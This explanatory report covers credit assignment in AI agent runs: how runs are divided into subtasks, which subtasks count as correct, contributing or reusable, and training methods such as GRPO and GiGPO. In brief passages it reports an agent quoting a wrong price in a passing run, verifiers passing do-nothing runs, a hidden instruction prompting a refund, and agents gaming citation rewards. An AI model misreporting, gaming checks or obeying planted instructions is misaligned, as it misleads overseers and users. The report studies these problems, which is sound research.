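# Credit for the parts of a finished agent run: deciding which subtasks succeeded and can be reused

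## What does it mean for part of a finished run to have succeeded?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the decisions behind a result deserve credit or blame for it. A chess program that loses after sixty moves has only the loss to learn from, and any of those moves could have caused it. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software, raise the same problem. An agent may work through dozens of web pages, files and database calls before a test marks the whole run as a pass or a fail. Developers want to reuse the parts that worked, so they need to know which parts those were.

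In 1961, Marvin Minsky remarked that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind every success, which makes it difficult to divide the credit among them. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes its sense of "temporal" credit from that remark. Giving each decision an equal share would be fair if the decisions worked independently, but in an agent's task they rarely do, because later steps build on earlier ones, as when step 30 acts on what step 4 found.

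### The parts of a run

A step is one action by the agent, such as a search or a few lines of code, together with what the environment returned. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents reuse past work, describes the usual loop. The language model picks an action based on everything so far, the environment returns an observation, and this repeats until the agent signals that it has finished or reaches a step limit. The complete attempt is called a run, "trajectory" or "rollout". A subtask is a group of consecutive steps that serves one intermediate goal, such as logging in to an account or finding a file. Some agents plan their subtasks as they go, but many logs are one long sequence of steps with no subtask boundaries marked.

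Agent runs are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that they take from 10 to over 100 turns, where a turn is roughly what this report calls a step. A run routinely passes 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and can exceed 500,000. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. For comparison, a model that solves a maths problem in a single response writes between 500 and a little over 30,000 tokens. The four coding agents compared in *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) averaged 20 to 44 steps per run.

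When the run ends, a verifier, which is a procedure and usually ordinary code, checks it and returns a verdict on the whole run. The verdict is most often pass or fail, and sometimes a score between 0 and 1. For a coding task, the verifier may be a test suite. For office work or customer service, it often compares the final state of a database with a gold answer, which is a reference answer or final state known to be correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, defines the outcome of a run as the final state of the environment. For a flight booking, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent wrote that it had booked the flight.

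A verifier can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a run. τ²-bench tests how well agents serve simulated customers of, for example, a shop or an airline. According to *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers, an agent that does nothing gets full marks on 23 of the benchmark's tasks, and on another 33 the official verifier passes at least one near miss, such as a run that skips a required step. By contrast, Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from the same benchmark that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the policy that got the customer a better result than the expected one.

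Some questions, especially those about a single step, have no mechanical check. Developers often give these to a judge, a language model that reads all or part of a run and assesses it. The judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it is given to read. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) set up a simulated refund desk and planted known errors in correct runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. The closing message to the customer is the same with or without that check. A judge given only the request and the closing message flagged runs with such unchanged messages exactly as often as the clean runs they came from. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 runs whose errors left the message unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs.

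### What people do with the credit

Credit is the share of a run's success or failure assigned to one step or subtask. Developers use it to decide what to put in an agent's memory, a store of material from earlier runs that the agent can read in later ones. The material may be a lesson, which is written advice that a model draws from a finished run, or a skill, which is a reusable procedure in text or code.

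Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that a run is usually labeled only as a success or a failure, which doesn't identify which of its many actions caused the outcome. The model that writes the lesson therefore has to guess. In one of their examples, from a text simulation of household chores, a task involving a lamp was complete, according to a stored rule, once the object sat beside the lit lamp. The run that the rule was drawn from contradicted it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without memory.

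The other use is training. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the model so that actions from good runs become more likely and actions from bad runs less likely. The strength of the adjustment depends on the advantage, which is how much better an action or a run did than some baseline. Under a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times and the average verdict is the baseline. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and three of four attempts pass, the average is 0.75. The failed run has an advantage of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, and every action in it receives that same value. Zhang describes a run with one wrong tool call at turn 3, followed by dozens of correct actions that receive the same penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who propose finer credit in *VICT*, write that final outcomes "erase the reason why a trajectory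 succeeded or failed".

### The refund run

In an invented example, an online shop asks an agent to refund all duplicate orders from March and email the total to the accounts department. The four subtasks are finding the March orders, identifying the duplicates, issuing the refunds and sending the email. March has 40 orders, six of them duplicates, and the shop's order tool returns up to 50 orders per page. The verifier compares the refunds in the database and the total in the email with a gold answer that covers all six duplicates.

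In version one, the agent requests pages until one comes back empty, which gives it all 40 orders. It then looks for orders that share a customer account, an item and a price, and finds five of the six duplicates. It misses the sixth because the customer placed it from a second account, although both orders have the same delivery address and the agent had the addresses in its list. The agent makes no further mistakes in the later steps. It refunds the five orders, adds them up and emails the correct total for those five, but the run fails because the sixth duplicate was not refunded.

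In version two, the agent reads the first page of orders and stops without checking for a second. There happens to be only one page. The agent compares delivery addresses as well as accounts, finds all six duplicates, refunds them and sends the correct total, so the run passes.

Suppose a developer saves only the subtasks from passing runs. The memory then contains the procedure that reads one page but not the one that reads every page, so an agent that reuses the saved procedure in a month with 60 orders misses ten of them.

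Blame is just as easy to misplace. In version one a refund is missing, so the subtask that issues refunds looks responsible, even though it followed its list exactly. The decisive error, meaning the mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, lies in identifying the duplicates. Blaming the refund subtask would be a misattribution, which is credit or blame for a part that did not earn it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) makes the same point about a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision from the step before.

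### Correctness, contribution and reusability

A subtask can succeed in at least three senses. It is correct if it met its own goal given its inputs. It contributed if the outcome would have been worse had the agent skipped it entirely. It is reusable if its procedure would work on other tasks. The table applies these tests to subtasks from the refund run, with a detail changed in two of them.

| Subtask | Correct | Contributed | Reusable |
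|---|---|---|---|
| Version one: finding orders by requesting pages until one comes back empty | Yes | No | Yes |
| Version one: identifying duplicates by account, item and price | No | No | Yes, where each customer has one account |
| Version one, changed: issuing refunds with a script that contains the five order numbers | Yes | No | No |
| Version two: finding orders by reading the first page, when there is only one | Yes | Yes | No |
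| Version two, changed: reading the first page of two, when no order on the second belongs to a duplicate pair | No | Yes | No |

The script with five order numbers in it is correct, because it refunds the orders it should. But it doesn't contribute to a successful run, since the run fails anyway, and it can't be reused, since the numbers will be useless next month. Matching by account is reusable because it is a decent rule for most shops, but it was not correct and did not contribute in this run, because one of this shop's customers didn't fit the rule. In the changed version two, the agent finds fifty of the orders it was looking for and misses ten. That subtask isn't correct, but it contributed, because there would have been no refunds without those fifty orders.

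Correctness depends on how the subtask's goal is worded. In version one, the agent met the goal "refund the orders on the list" but not the goal "refund every duplicate". Using the second wording moves the blame one subtask later, even though the run itself is the same. The phrase "given its inputs" is meant to prevent this.

A run that passes can also contain errors. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 63 airline runs by the model Mistral-Large-3 that earned full reward but that a judge flagged for breaches of procedure. A review confirmed 60 of the 63 complaints. In one run, the agent quoted a total of $282 when its own tool results implied $542.

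Whether a subtask contributed depends on how the outcome is scored and what the subtask is compared with. Every subtask of version one gets a "no" in the table because a plain fail is already the lowest score. If the verifier gave partial marks for five refunds out of six, the same subtasks would all have contributed. In version two, reading one page contributed a good deal compared with reading none, but nothing compared with reading every page, so a formal definition has to specify what would have replaced the subtask.

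People who label runs by hand already distinguish whether a step contributed from whether it was correct. For *CodeTracer*, Li and colleagues went through thousands of coding runs. In the successful ones, they marked redundant steps and trial and error, meaning actions that added nothing to the final solution or that the agent later undid. A redundant step need not contain any mistake. In the failed runs, they worked backwards from the failing test to the earliest decision that led to the failure. The annotators had the reference solution and could run the environment, but they still disagreed on a fair number of these critical steps. On the runs that two of them labelled independently, agreement was decent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

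Unlike the others, reusability concerns tasks that nobody has run yet. The log of version two contains no trace of the second page, which would have exposed the flaw in the procedure. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well verified successes could be reused. They stored 623 runs that had all passed their verifiers, then wrote 2,391 new tasks that kept the workflow of an old run but changed details such as the person, the file or the date. A whole old run includes its old names and paths, detours and failed attempts. The agent did worse with a whole old run than with a short note written from the same run for the new task. The note covered which procedure to keep, which values to look up afresh, when not to reuse the procedure and what to check. It brought average success to 62.3%, a gain of 10.7 points. Both groups of attempts drew on the same successes, so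 the correctness of the old runs cannot explain the gap.

A small change can sometimes make a useless procedure reusable. Feng and colleagues store code skills as functions in which the details of the original task become parameters, and that change alone would make the script with the five order numbers reusable. The fix for version two is about as short. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) prints a starter playbook for agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The playbook includes the rule that "Paginated APIs require looping", with a line of code that requests pages until one comes back empty. This rule is the procedure from version one that a pass-only memory would have thrown away.

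Zhang similarly warns that how well a step predicts success, how plausible it looks and how much of the outcome it caused are different quantities, which researchers should not merge into one number called "credit". The refund run suggests that merging them is tempting because, in many runs, a correct subtask also helps the run and works next time.

Crediting a flawed subtask because the run passed affects memory and training differently. If an agent reads only the first page of orders and the run still passes, one stored lesson from that run is enough to send later agents to the first page only. Training averages over many runs, so if a fair share of the training tasks have orders on a second page, reading only the first will fail often enough for the penalties to discourage it. If the orders fit on one page in every task, reading only the first page earns the same reward as looping through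 all the pages, and training on those verdicts will never correct the habit.

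## How is a run divided into subtasks, and does the size of the unit matter?

The refund example listed its four subtasks in advance. When a log has no such divisions, a developer must decide where a subtask begins and ends before crediting or storing it.

### Drawing the boundaries

One way to divide a run is to plan each subtask before doing it. Feng and colleagues gave a single language model three roles. The planner reads the task and a summary of progress, then proposes the next subtask or declares the task complete. The executor carries out that subtask step by step and ends it with a command. The summarizer records the results, including any data that later subtasks will need, and the next executor works from this summary instead of the full log. In the refund run, the planner might start with "find all orders from March", and the summary would include the list of 40 orders.

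Alternatively, the agent works in one continuous loop and announces each change of phase. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents label each phase as analyze, reproduce, edit or verify, where "reproduce" means triggering the reported bug. When a phase ends, the agent names the next category and describes what it is about to do. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (Wei, 2026), a phase begins when the agent states what it thinks is causing a bug and lasts until it adopts another explanation or the run ends. Half of these phases had fewer than ten tool calls, while one in ten had 37 or more. The announcements made up just under a tenth of the text the agents wrote. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent writes KEEP or SWITCH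 at every turn, and training adjusts that choice too.

Announcements help only if the developer asks for them before the run. For existing logs, a language model can draw the boundaries. In *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a finished run, marks each point where the agent turned to a different job, and then looks for smaller jobs within each piece. In *DENSE* (2026), a model starts by grouping neighbouring actions into small subtasks, then groups those into larger ones. Its prompt recommends a cut where the agent stops exploring and does something irreversible, such as overwriting a file, which separates the trial and error from the resulting procedure.

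A model that divides a run into subtasks after reading the whole log may name a goal that the agent did not yet have. A prompt in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) therefore requires each subgoal to be justified by what the agent could observe at the start of the subtask. The prompt also requires every action, including mistakes and loops, to belong to exactly one subtask.

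Whether a subtask succeeded depends on how its goal is worded, so it also matters who writes the goal. Suppose an agent reads only the first of two pages of orders. A planner might have written the goal as "find all orders from March", which the agent did not meet. A model reading the log afterwards might write it as "read the first page of orders", which the agent did meet.

Zheng and colleagues compared their boundaries with 2,948 stages that human annotators had marked in 405 coding runs from the CodeTracer benchmark. Their main measure, B³ F1, shows how well a method groups steps that belong together, with 1 as a perfect score. For each step, it combines the share of the step's group that comes from the same human stage with the share of that stage that the group contains. GPT-5.6 scored 0.764, compared with 0.663 for a statistical rule and 0.541 for grouping steps by type of action.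 GPT-5.6 did much worse at placing cuts exactly where the annotators had, with an F1 of 0.480. It mostly erred by cutting too finely, though how finely to cut is partly a matter of taste. With the same instruction, it cut more coarsely on a collection of desktop tasks and scored only 0.448.

The subtask boundaries that an agent announces are hard to recover from the rest of the log. Wei deleted the announcements from 13 runs and tried to find the 40 boundaries by reading the commands and their outputs. Wei placed 62 marks, which matched 24 of the boundaries; 62 random marks would have matched about 12. A rule that placed a boundary each time the agent finished running tests did no better than chance.

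### When a boundary is in the wrong place

In version one of the refund run, the page loop made two requests. The first returned all 40 orders and the second returned none. If the boundary between subtasks falls between these requests, the first subtask consists of reading one page. A developer who stores it gets the flawed procedure from version two, even though the agent did the job properly. The second request, which made the procedure safe, becomes the first step of "identifying the duplicates", where it makes no sense.

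Leaving out a boundary can put blame on the wrong steps. If identifying the duplicates and refunding them form one subtask, the whole subtask counts as failed, and the refund steps are blamed for the earlier identification mistake. Cutting too finely is usually safer for assigning blame, since each fragment still contains one kind of work. But it can ruin a procedure that someone wants to reuse, as the page loop shows.

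Cutting a run at fixed intervals, such as every ten steps, can lead to either mistake. According to *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), naive chunking also separates actions from the observations that go with them. The paper's method sets a minimum and maximum length, looks for a safe place to cut between them, and cuts at the maximum if it finds none.

To compare announced boundaries with equal-length cuts, Wei deleted the announcements from 374 runs and had a model match each block of actions to the explanation the agent was pursuing at the time. The model was right for 49.5% of the announced blocks and 43.1% of the equal-length ones, where guessing would give about 21%. The announced boundaries were only slightly better, and leaving very short blocks out of the test favoured them.

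Information can also go missing between planned subtasks. The planner's prompt in Feng and colleagues' study gives the example of a user who wants only the weightlifting benches from a shopping cart that also holds other items. If the planner writes "place the order for all items in the cart", the run will fail even if the executor follows its instructions perfectly. The mistake is in the planner's wording of the subtask, so checking the executor's steps won't reveal it.

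### Skills from whole tasks and from subtasks

Feng and colleagues tested whether the size of the unit matters for reuse by comparing two agents. One handled each task in a single loop and stored one skill from the whole run. The other used the planner, executor and summarizer and stored one skill per subtask. Both wrote skills from the same prompt, either as text notes or as Python functions, and retrieved up to five at a time. The tests covered 417 tasks from AppWorld, 300 from OfficeBench, which involves documents, email and calendars, and 92 data science problems from KramaBench. They used 11 models, from the small Gemma-3-4B to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

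The table shows the average success over all models and benchmarks. The brackets show the percentage-point change from the same agent without memory.

| Agent | No memory | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% (−1.2) | 18.0% (−4.1) |
| Subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% (+1.9) | 25.3% (+0.5) |

So on average, skills from subtasks improved performance, but those from whole tasks reduced it. These effects are small, but they persisted when the experiment was repeated on four of the models with the tasks in a different order. For those four, text skills from subtasks added 3.8 points in the original order and 3.6 in the new one. Working in subtasks also helped without any memory, although it took 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens per task.

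The two agents work differently, so the skills might not explain the gap between them. To test this, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask agent's skills to the whole-task agent, using Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Its success rate was 9.9 points higher than with its own skills, which is good evidence that the skills matter. Compared with having no memory, the borrowed skills helped only on AppWorld, by 12.4 points. On the other two benchmarks, the agent did about as well as with no memory, whereas its own skills had made it worse.

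The averages hide large differences between models. Whole-task code skills cut GPT-OSS-120B's success on AppWorld from 27.3% to 1.0%. In 69% of the tasks, the agent called a stored whole-task function and stopped within two steps. This model accounts for nearly half of the 4.1-point average loss, although the other ten still lost about 2.5 points. Whole-task skills helped mainly where the agent did very badly without them. With whole-task text skills on AppWorld, Qwen3-235B rose from 7.4% to 18.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, fell from 68.1% to 58.0%.

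Subtask skills sometimes lowered success too. In text form, they did so in 12 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark, mostly by less than two points. Gemma-3-27B did worse with them on all three benchmarks, dropping 5 points on OfficeBench. In code form, they lowered Nemotron-Super-120B's success on KramaBench by almost 10 points. Text wasn't always better than code either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro got its best AppWorld result, 77.5%, with code skills from subtasks.

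### The skill utility score

Feng and colleagues also propose a score that estimates how useful a skill will be, using only the text of the skill and a list of task descriptions. An embedding model converts each text into numbers, so that a program can calculate how similar a skill is to each task. The score multiplies two quantities:

utility = specificity × abstractness

Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other. A skill that resembles no task scores near 0.

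Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance spreads over the tasks. If c is the list of similarities to the N tasks, then

abstractness = exp(H(p)) / N, where p = softmax(c / 0.1)

The softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. A task that is 0.1 more similar to the skill than another gets a share about 2.7 times as large. H is the entropy of the shares, and exp(H) is effectively the number of tasks for which the skill is relevant. Abstractness ranges from 1/N, when one task has the entire share, to 1, when the skill is equally similar to every task.

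The script with five order numbers in it would probably be specific but not abstract, because it closely resembles a single task. The advice "check your work" would be abstract, since it is about equally relevant to every task, but it would not be specific because it closely matches none of them. Multiplying specificity by abstractness gives both the script and the advice a low score.

Feng and colleagues grouped tasks by the average utility of the skills the agent retrieved. From the lowest group to the highest, success rose from 14.0% to 24.5% for the whole-task agent and from 22.8% to 31.0% for the subtask agent. To test whether the skills caused this, they split each library at its median utility and ran the same tasks with one half at a time. The high-utility half did better in all six comparisons, but with skills from subtasks it led by only 0.9 points on AppWorld and KramaBench and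 2.5 on OfficeBench.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the skill is correct. "Read the first page of orders" and "request pages until one comes back empty" would probably get similar scores, since both are relevant to the same tasks. A developer can use the score to filter out irrelevant skills, but not to tell a sound procedure from a flawed one.

### A subtask memory for software engineering

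A whole task can be too large a unit for looking up advice, because similarly named tasks can involve different parts of the software. Shen and colleagues give the example of two bug-fixing tasks, "Fix Login Button" and "Fix Login Timeout". The first usually involves interface code and the second servers or databases, so advice from one could easily mislead an agent working on the other.

Each entry in their memory has a category, a description and an experience. The category is one of the four phases. The description contains the subtask's objective and some keywords, and the experience is the lesson a model drew from the subtask. When an agent starts a subtask, the system retrieves the entry in the same category whose description is most similar to the agent's own.

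In one case, multiplying a variable by a polynomial failed in the maths library SymPy, although the reverse order worked. The agent without memory did not fix the bug, and a memory of whole tasks supplied only loosely related advice. The subtask memory had an entry about this pattern from an earlier analyze phase, with advice to check whether the code defines the reversed operation. The agent fixed the bug using that entry and a similar one for the edit phase.

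Shen and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The memory started empty and grew as the agent worked through the issues. The table shows the percentage of issues solved, averaged over three runs with the issues in different orders.

| Model | No memory | Whole-task memory | Subtask memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3 | 37.8 | 41.9 |
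| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5 | 55.1 | 60.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2 | 51.1 | 56.1 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 63.5 | 63.3 | 65.8 |

Subtask memory added 4.7 points on average, while whole-task memory added about half a point. In the run that Shen and colleagues analysed in detail, long tasks benefited most. Success rose by 8.7 points on issues where the agent without memory had needed more than 28 steps, but by only 1.8 points where it had needed 18 or fewer.

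The smaller unit did not produce the full gain by itself. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the full method added 3.9 points. The gain fell to 1.6 points without the category filter and to 1.2 with raw logs in place of lessons. Announcing phases without using any memory gave a gain of 1.0 point. Results varied by about a point from run to run, so it's unclear whether these three smaller gains are real.

In February 2026, the month the paper appeared, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified as a measure of progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as a reason, meaning that models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. OpenAI later also cited fundamental flaws in the benchmark's design. These problems should matter less for a comparison between memories than for the scores themselves, because the same model produced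 every figure in a row of the table. The age of the models may be a bigger concern, because Claude 4.0 Sonnet, the best of the four, gained the least, and today's models are far stronger. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 9.2 points on AppWorld from subtask code skills in Feng and colleagues' study, so strong models can still benefit.

### How small should the unit be?

Neither study compared subtasks of different sizes. Feng and colleagues told their planner to use at most five subtasks and not to make any of them, except the last, a single call. Their results therefore favour a few subtasks over one, but don't show whether twenty would be better.

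There are reasons not to divide a run all the way into single steps. Wei points out that the same search command can be decisive under one explanation of a bug and irrelevant under another, so it has no fixed value. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) compares scoring subgoals with scoring single steps during training. A small model divides each attempt into subgoals and matches each one to a description of the skill involved, which includes a scoring guide and a list of typical errors. A judge then scores the subgoal from 0 to 3. A small Qwen3 model trained this way scored 63.3% on the AIME25 maths competition, up from 43.3% before training. When the judge scored individual steps instead, the model reached 51.7%. On BFCL, a test of tool use, the scores were 51.3 for subgoals and 44.6 for steps. But only the judge of subgoals had the scoring guides, so the size of the unit may not be the reason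 for the difference.

How much detail a developer puts into a written skill is a separate question. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) varied how abstractly a skill document presented its content and whether it included a worked example. The effects were small and uncertain, and differed between the two models tested.

### Skills from failed runs

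The two memory studies support using the smaller unit, but they don't show that a verdict can be used to pick out the subtasks worth keeping. Feng and colleagues' agents stored skills whether or not they had solved the task, and between 75% and 83% of the skills came from unsolved tasks. The subtask skills still helped, perhaps partly because the AppWorld prompt included a request for surprising facts about the apps, such as a login that expects a username instead of an email address. Such a fact is true and useful even if the agent later fails the task.

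In Shen and colleagues' system, the model that carried out a subtask also judges whether it did so correctly, then records either a pattern to follow or an error to avoid. It does this as soon as the subtask ends, before the run has a verdict. The study didn't measure how often these judgments were right. Testing the effect of selecting runs by verdict would require comparing two libraries with the same unit size, one built only from passing runs and the other from all runs.

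## What can a pass or fail on the whole run say about its parts?

The simplest way to use a verdict is to apply it to every step of the run. A developer who stores skills only from passing runs does this, and so does GRPO. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts, such as a maths solution written in one go. Equal credit becomes less and less informative over the much longer runs of agents.

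### The arithmetic of equal credit

GRPO compares each run's verdict with the average of its group. The usual version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight runs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, which gives these advantages:

- passing run: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- failing run: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Every step of the two passing runs gets +1.73, including a wrong click that the agent later undid. Every step of the six failing runs gets −0.58, including good steps that also appear in the passing runs. The rarer an outcome is, the larger the score, positive or negative, for each step of a run with that outcome. If only one of eight runs passes, each of its steps gets +2.65, and if only one fails, each of its steps gets −2.65.

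### What a failure reveals about ten subtasks

If a run has ten subtasks that each succeed independently with probability 0.9, and the run passes only if all ten succeed, then about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰) pass.

On average, about 8.5 of the 10 subtasks in a failed run succeed. The average across all runs is nine. The 34.9% of runs that pass contribute 10 × 0.349 ≈ 3.49 of those nine, which leaves 5.51 for the 65.1% that fail, and 5.51 / 0.651 ≈ 8.5. About 60% of failed runs contain only one faulty subtask.

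So a failure only slightly lowers the chance that any one subtask was sound, from 90% to 85%. A pass is much more informative here, because it raises the chance to 100%.

Giving every step in a run equal credit still favours sound subtasks over faulty ones on average. With a 35% pass rate, GRPO gives about +1.37 to each step of a passing run and −0.73 to each step of a failing one. A faulty subtask always gets −0.73. A sound subtask is in a passing run 39% of the time, so it averages about +0.08. Training can pick up this difference over thousands of runs, even though each failed run penalises its sound subtasks as heavily as its faulty ones.

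These figures depend heavily on the two assumptions. If the subtasks aren't independent because the first faulty one spoils all those after it, 35% of runs still pass, but only about 36% of the subtasks in failed runs are sound. If all ten subtasks succeed or fail together, 90% of runs pass and the failed runs contain no sound subtasks.

The other assumption fails when a run can pass despite a mistake, perhaps because the agent recovers or the verifier doesn't check that part. If the ten-subtask run can still pass with one faulty subtask, 74% of runs pass, and just over half of those contain a faulty subtask. In version two of the refund run, for example, the agent read only one page of orders and the run still passed.

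### Comparing actions taken from the same state

A developer can learn more from several runs of the same task, because they often reach the same point and then do different things. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use this in a method called GiGPO. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task several times from the same starting point, and each run gets an advantage as in GRPO.
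2. A program finds every state that occurs more than once, within a run or across runs. A state is what the environment shows the agent, such as a particular web page.
3. For each action taken from that state, the program calculates a return, which is the run's final reward, reduced a little for every step between the action and the reward.
4. It subtracts the average return of all the actions taken from that state, which gives a step-level advantage.
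5. It adds the step-level advantage to the run-level one.

The paper illustrates this with WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a specified product. In run A, the agent opens item 2 from a page of search results, sees that it is the wrong product, goes back, opens item 1 and buys it. In run B, it clicks "Next page" from the same results and never finds the product. The table adds numbers to the example, multiplying the reward by 0.95 for each step of delay. To keep the arithmetic simple, it leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which Feng, Xue and colleagues treat as optional.

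| Action from the results page | Return | Step-level advantage | Run-level advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open item 1 (run A) | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.85 |
| Open item 2 (run A) | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Click "Next page" (run B) | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |

GRPO would give both clicks in run A the same credit. GiGPO ranks the three actions correctly, but it still rewards opening the wrong item almost as much as opening the right one, because the only difference between them is the delay. A third run in which the agent opens item 2, buys it and fails would widen the gap. The step-level advantages of the two clicks on item 2 would then average −0.02, compared with +0.50 for item 1. So GiGPO needs several runs that pass through the same state and end differently.

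Replay could test the clicks more directly by restoring the results page and trying each one, but it requires extra runs. GiGPO instead reuses the runs GRPO has already collected. Its extra calculation takes about half a second in a training iteration of roughly six minutes.

### When states don't recur

GiGPO works well in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with a limited number of rooms and objects. More than 65% of the states there recurred throughout training, early on partly because the untrained agent kept returning to the same ones.

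If no state recurs, every action is the only one in its group, so its step-level advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes GRPO. This happens on Search-QA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine, because each state contains retrieved documents and almost never recurs. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper about labelling steps by their role, leaves GiGPO's Search-QA result blank for this reason.

GiGPO can also do far worse than GRPO. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model for web research and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and other tools. The model scored 23.4% before training, 34.3% after GRPO and 13.3% after GiGPO. A lack of recurring states can't explain the gap by itself, because GiGPO without recurring states reduces to GRPO. One possible reason is that the few observations that recur in web research, such as error pages,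 come from very different points in a run.

*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) raises the more general problem that two runs can be in the same state with different amounts of the task done. In the refund run, the agent might see the same page of orders before it has identified any duplicates and again after refunding them all. Refunding a duplicate order is a good action the first time but a bad one the second. To handle this, a later method called HGPO combines groups that match on different amounts of history.

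Matching can be too strict as well as too loose. *STAPO* (2026) requires exact matches only where the environment's output is structured, and groups free-text observations that are similar enough.

### Averaging the steps that runs share

*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite observation, that runs of the same task often contain identical steps that receive contradictory credit. If all eight runs log in with the same command and only two pass, GRPO reinforces the command in those two and penalises it in the other six.

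SALT joins the runs into a graph. It merges two steps if the agent took the same action in the same situation and got the same result, where the situation includes the last three actions and observations. Merged steps get the average of their runs' advantages, and every other step keeps the advantage of its own run. In the group with two passes, a log-in shared by all eight runs therefore gets zero, and a step shared by both passing runs and two failing runs gets +0.58.

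Giving logging in zero credit is harmless in training, since the agent already does it in every run. But zero credit doesn't mean that the agent could have skipped logging in, because the verdicts can't show what would have happened without it. A developer who used SALT's numbers to choose which steps to store would discard the log-in.

SALT's results depend on how strictly it matches situations. When it compared only the most recent action and observation, it merged steps that didn't belong together and did worse than GRPO. When it compared the five most recent pairs, it merged so few steps that its results fell back towards GRPO's. SALT also needs enough runs to compare, and with only four per group, GRPO did slightly better.

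A step that occurs in only one failing run keeps its −0.58, however good it was. *Back to the Definition* (2026) criticises SALT for this. The paper's method also builds a graph but estimates an action's value from the states that follow it. An action that only one run took can then get useful credit if it led to a state from which other runs continued.

### Asking the agent which steps mattered

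In web research, much of the log may be searches that led nowhere. When the log grows too long, Yin and colleagues have the agent replace it with a summary and cite the turns that contained critical evidence. Training then gives those turns extra weight.

An agent could exploit this by citing everything, so Self-Credit compares citations across the group. It treats two searches as the same if they return largely the same documents. The weight of a cited turn then depends on which runs cite it:

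- If at least two passing runs cite it and no failing run does, the turn gets the largest boost.
- If passing and failing runs both cite it, it gets no boost.
- If at least two failing runs cite it and no passing run does, its penalty can increase.
- Any other cited turn gets the standard boost in a passing run and no change in a failing one.

Self-Credit multiplies the run's advantage by weights that are all at least 1. It can therefore make training reinforce or penalise a step more strongly, but it can't turn a penalty into reinforcement or the reverse. A useful search in a failing run still gets the full penalty, and may get a larger one if several failing runs cite it.

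Yin and colleagues tested Self-Credit on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent searches a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions. Qwen3-8B scored 40.6% with Self-Credit, 32.1% with summaries but no step-level credit, and 27.7% with GRPO, so part of the gain over GRPO comes from the summaries. Qwen3-32B scored 47.0% with Self-Credit, 36.9% with summaries alone, and 33.3% with GRPO. The test set has only 83 questions, so each one changes the score by 1.2 percentage points.

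Removing the penalties for repeated failures lowered the 8B model's score to 26.5%, because the model searched excessively and didn't learn to commit to an answer. Citing random turns instead of the ones the agent chose lowered the score to 32.5%. Yin and colleagues also compared the citations with the turns that a stronger model considered relevant. The 32B model's citations had an F1 of 71.7%, which combines the share of cited turns that were relevant with the share of relevant turns that were cited. Citing every turn would have scored 60.1%.

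*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) asks the agent to grade its subtasks. It describes two runs of a science experiment that both end with a reward of 0.4. In one, the agent doesn't gather all the items it needs, and in the other, it gathers them but misinterprets the results. GRPO gives both runs the same advantage.

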